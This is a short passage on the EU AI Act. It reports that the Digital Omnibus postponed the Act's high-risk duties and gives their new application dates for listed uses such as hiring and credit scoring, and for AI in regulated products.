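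These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules, according to the National Law Review. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.
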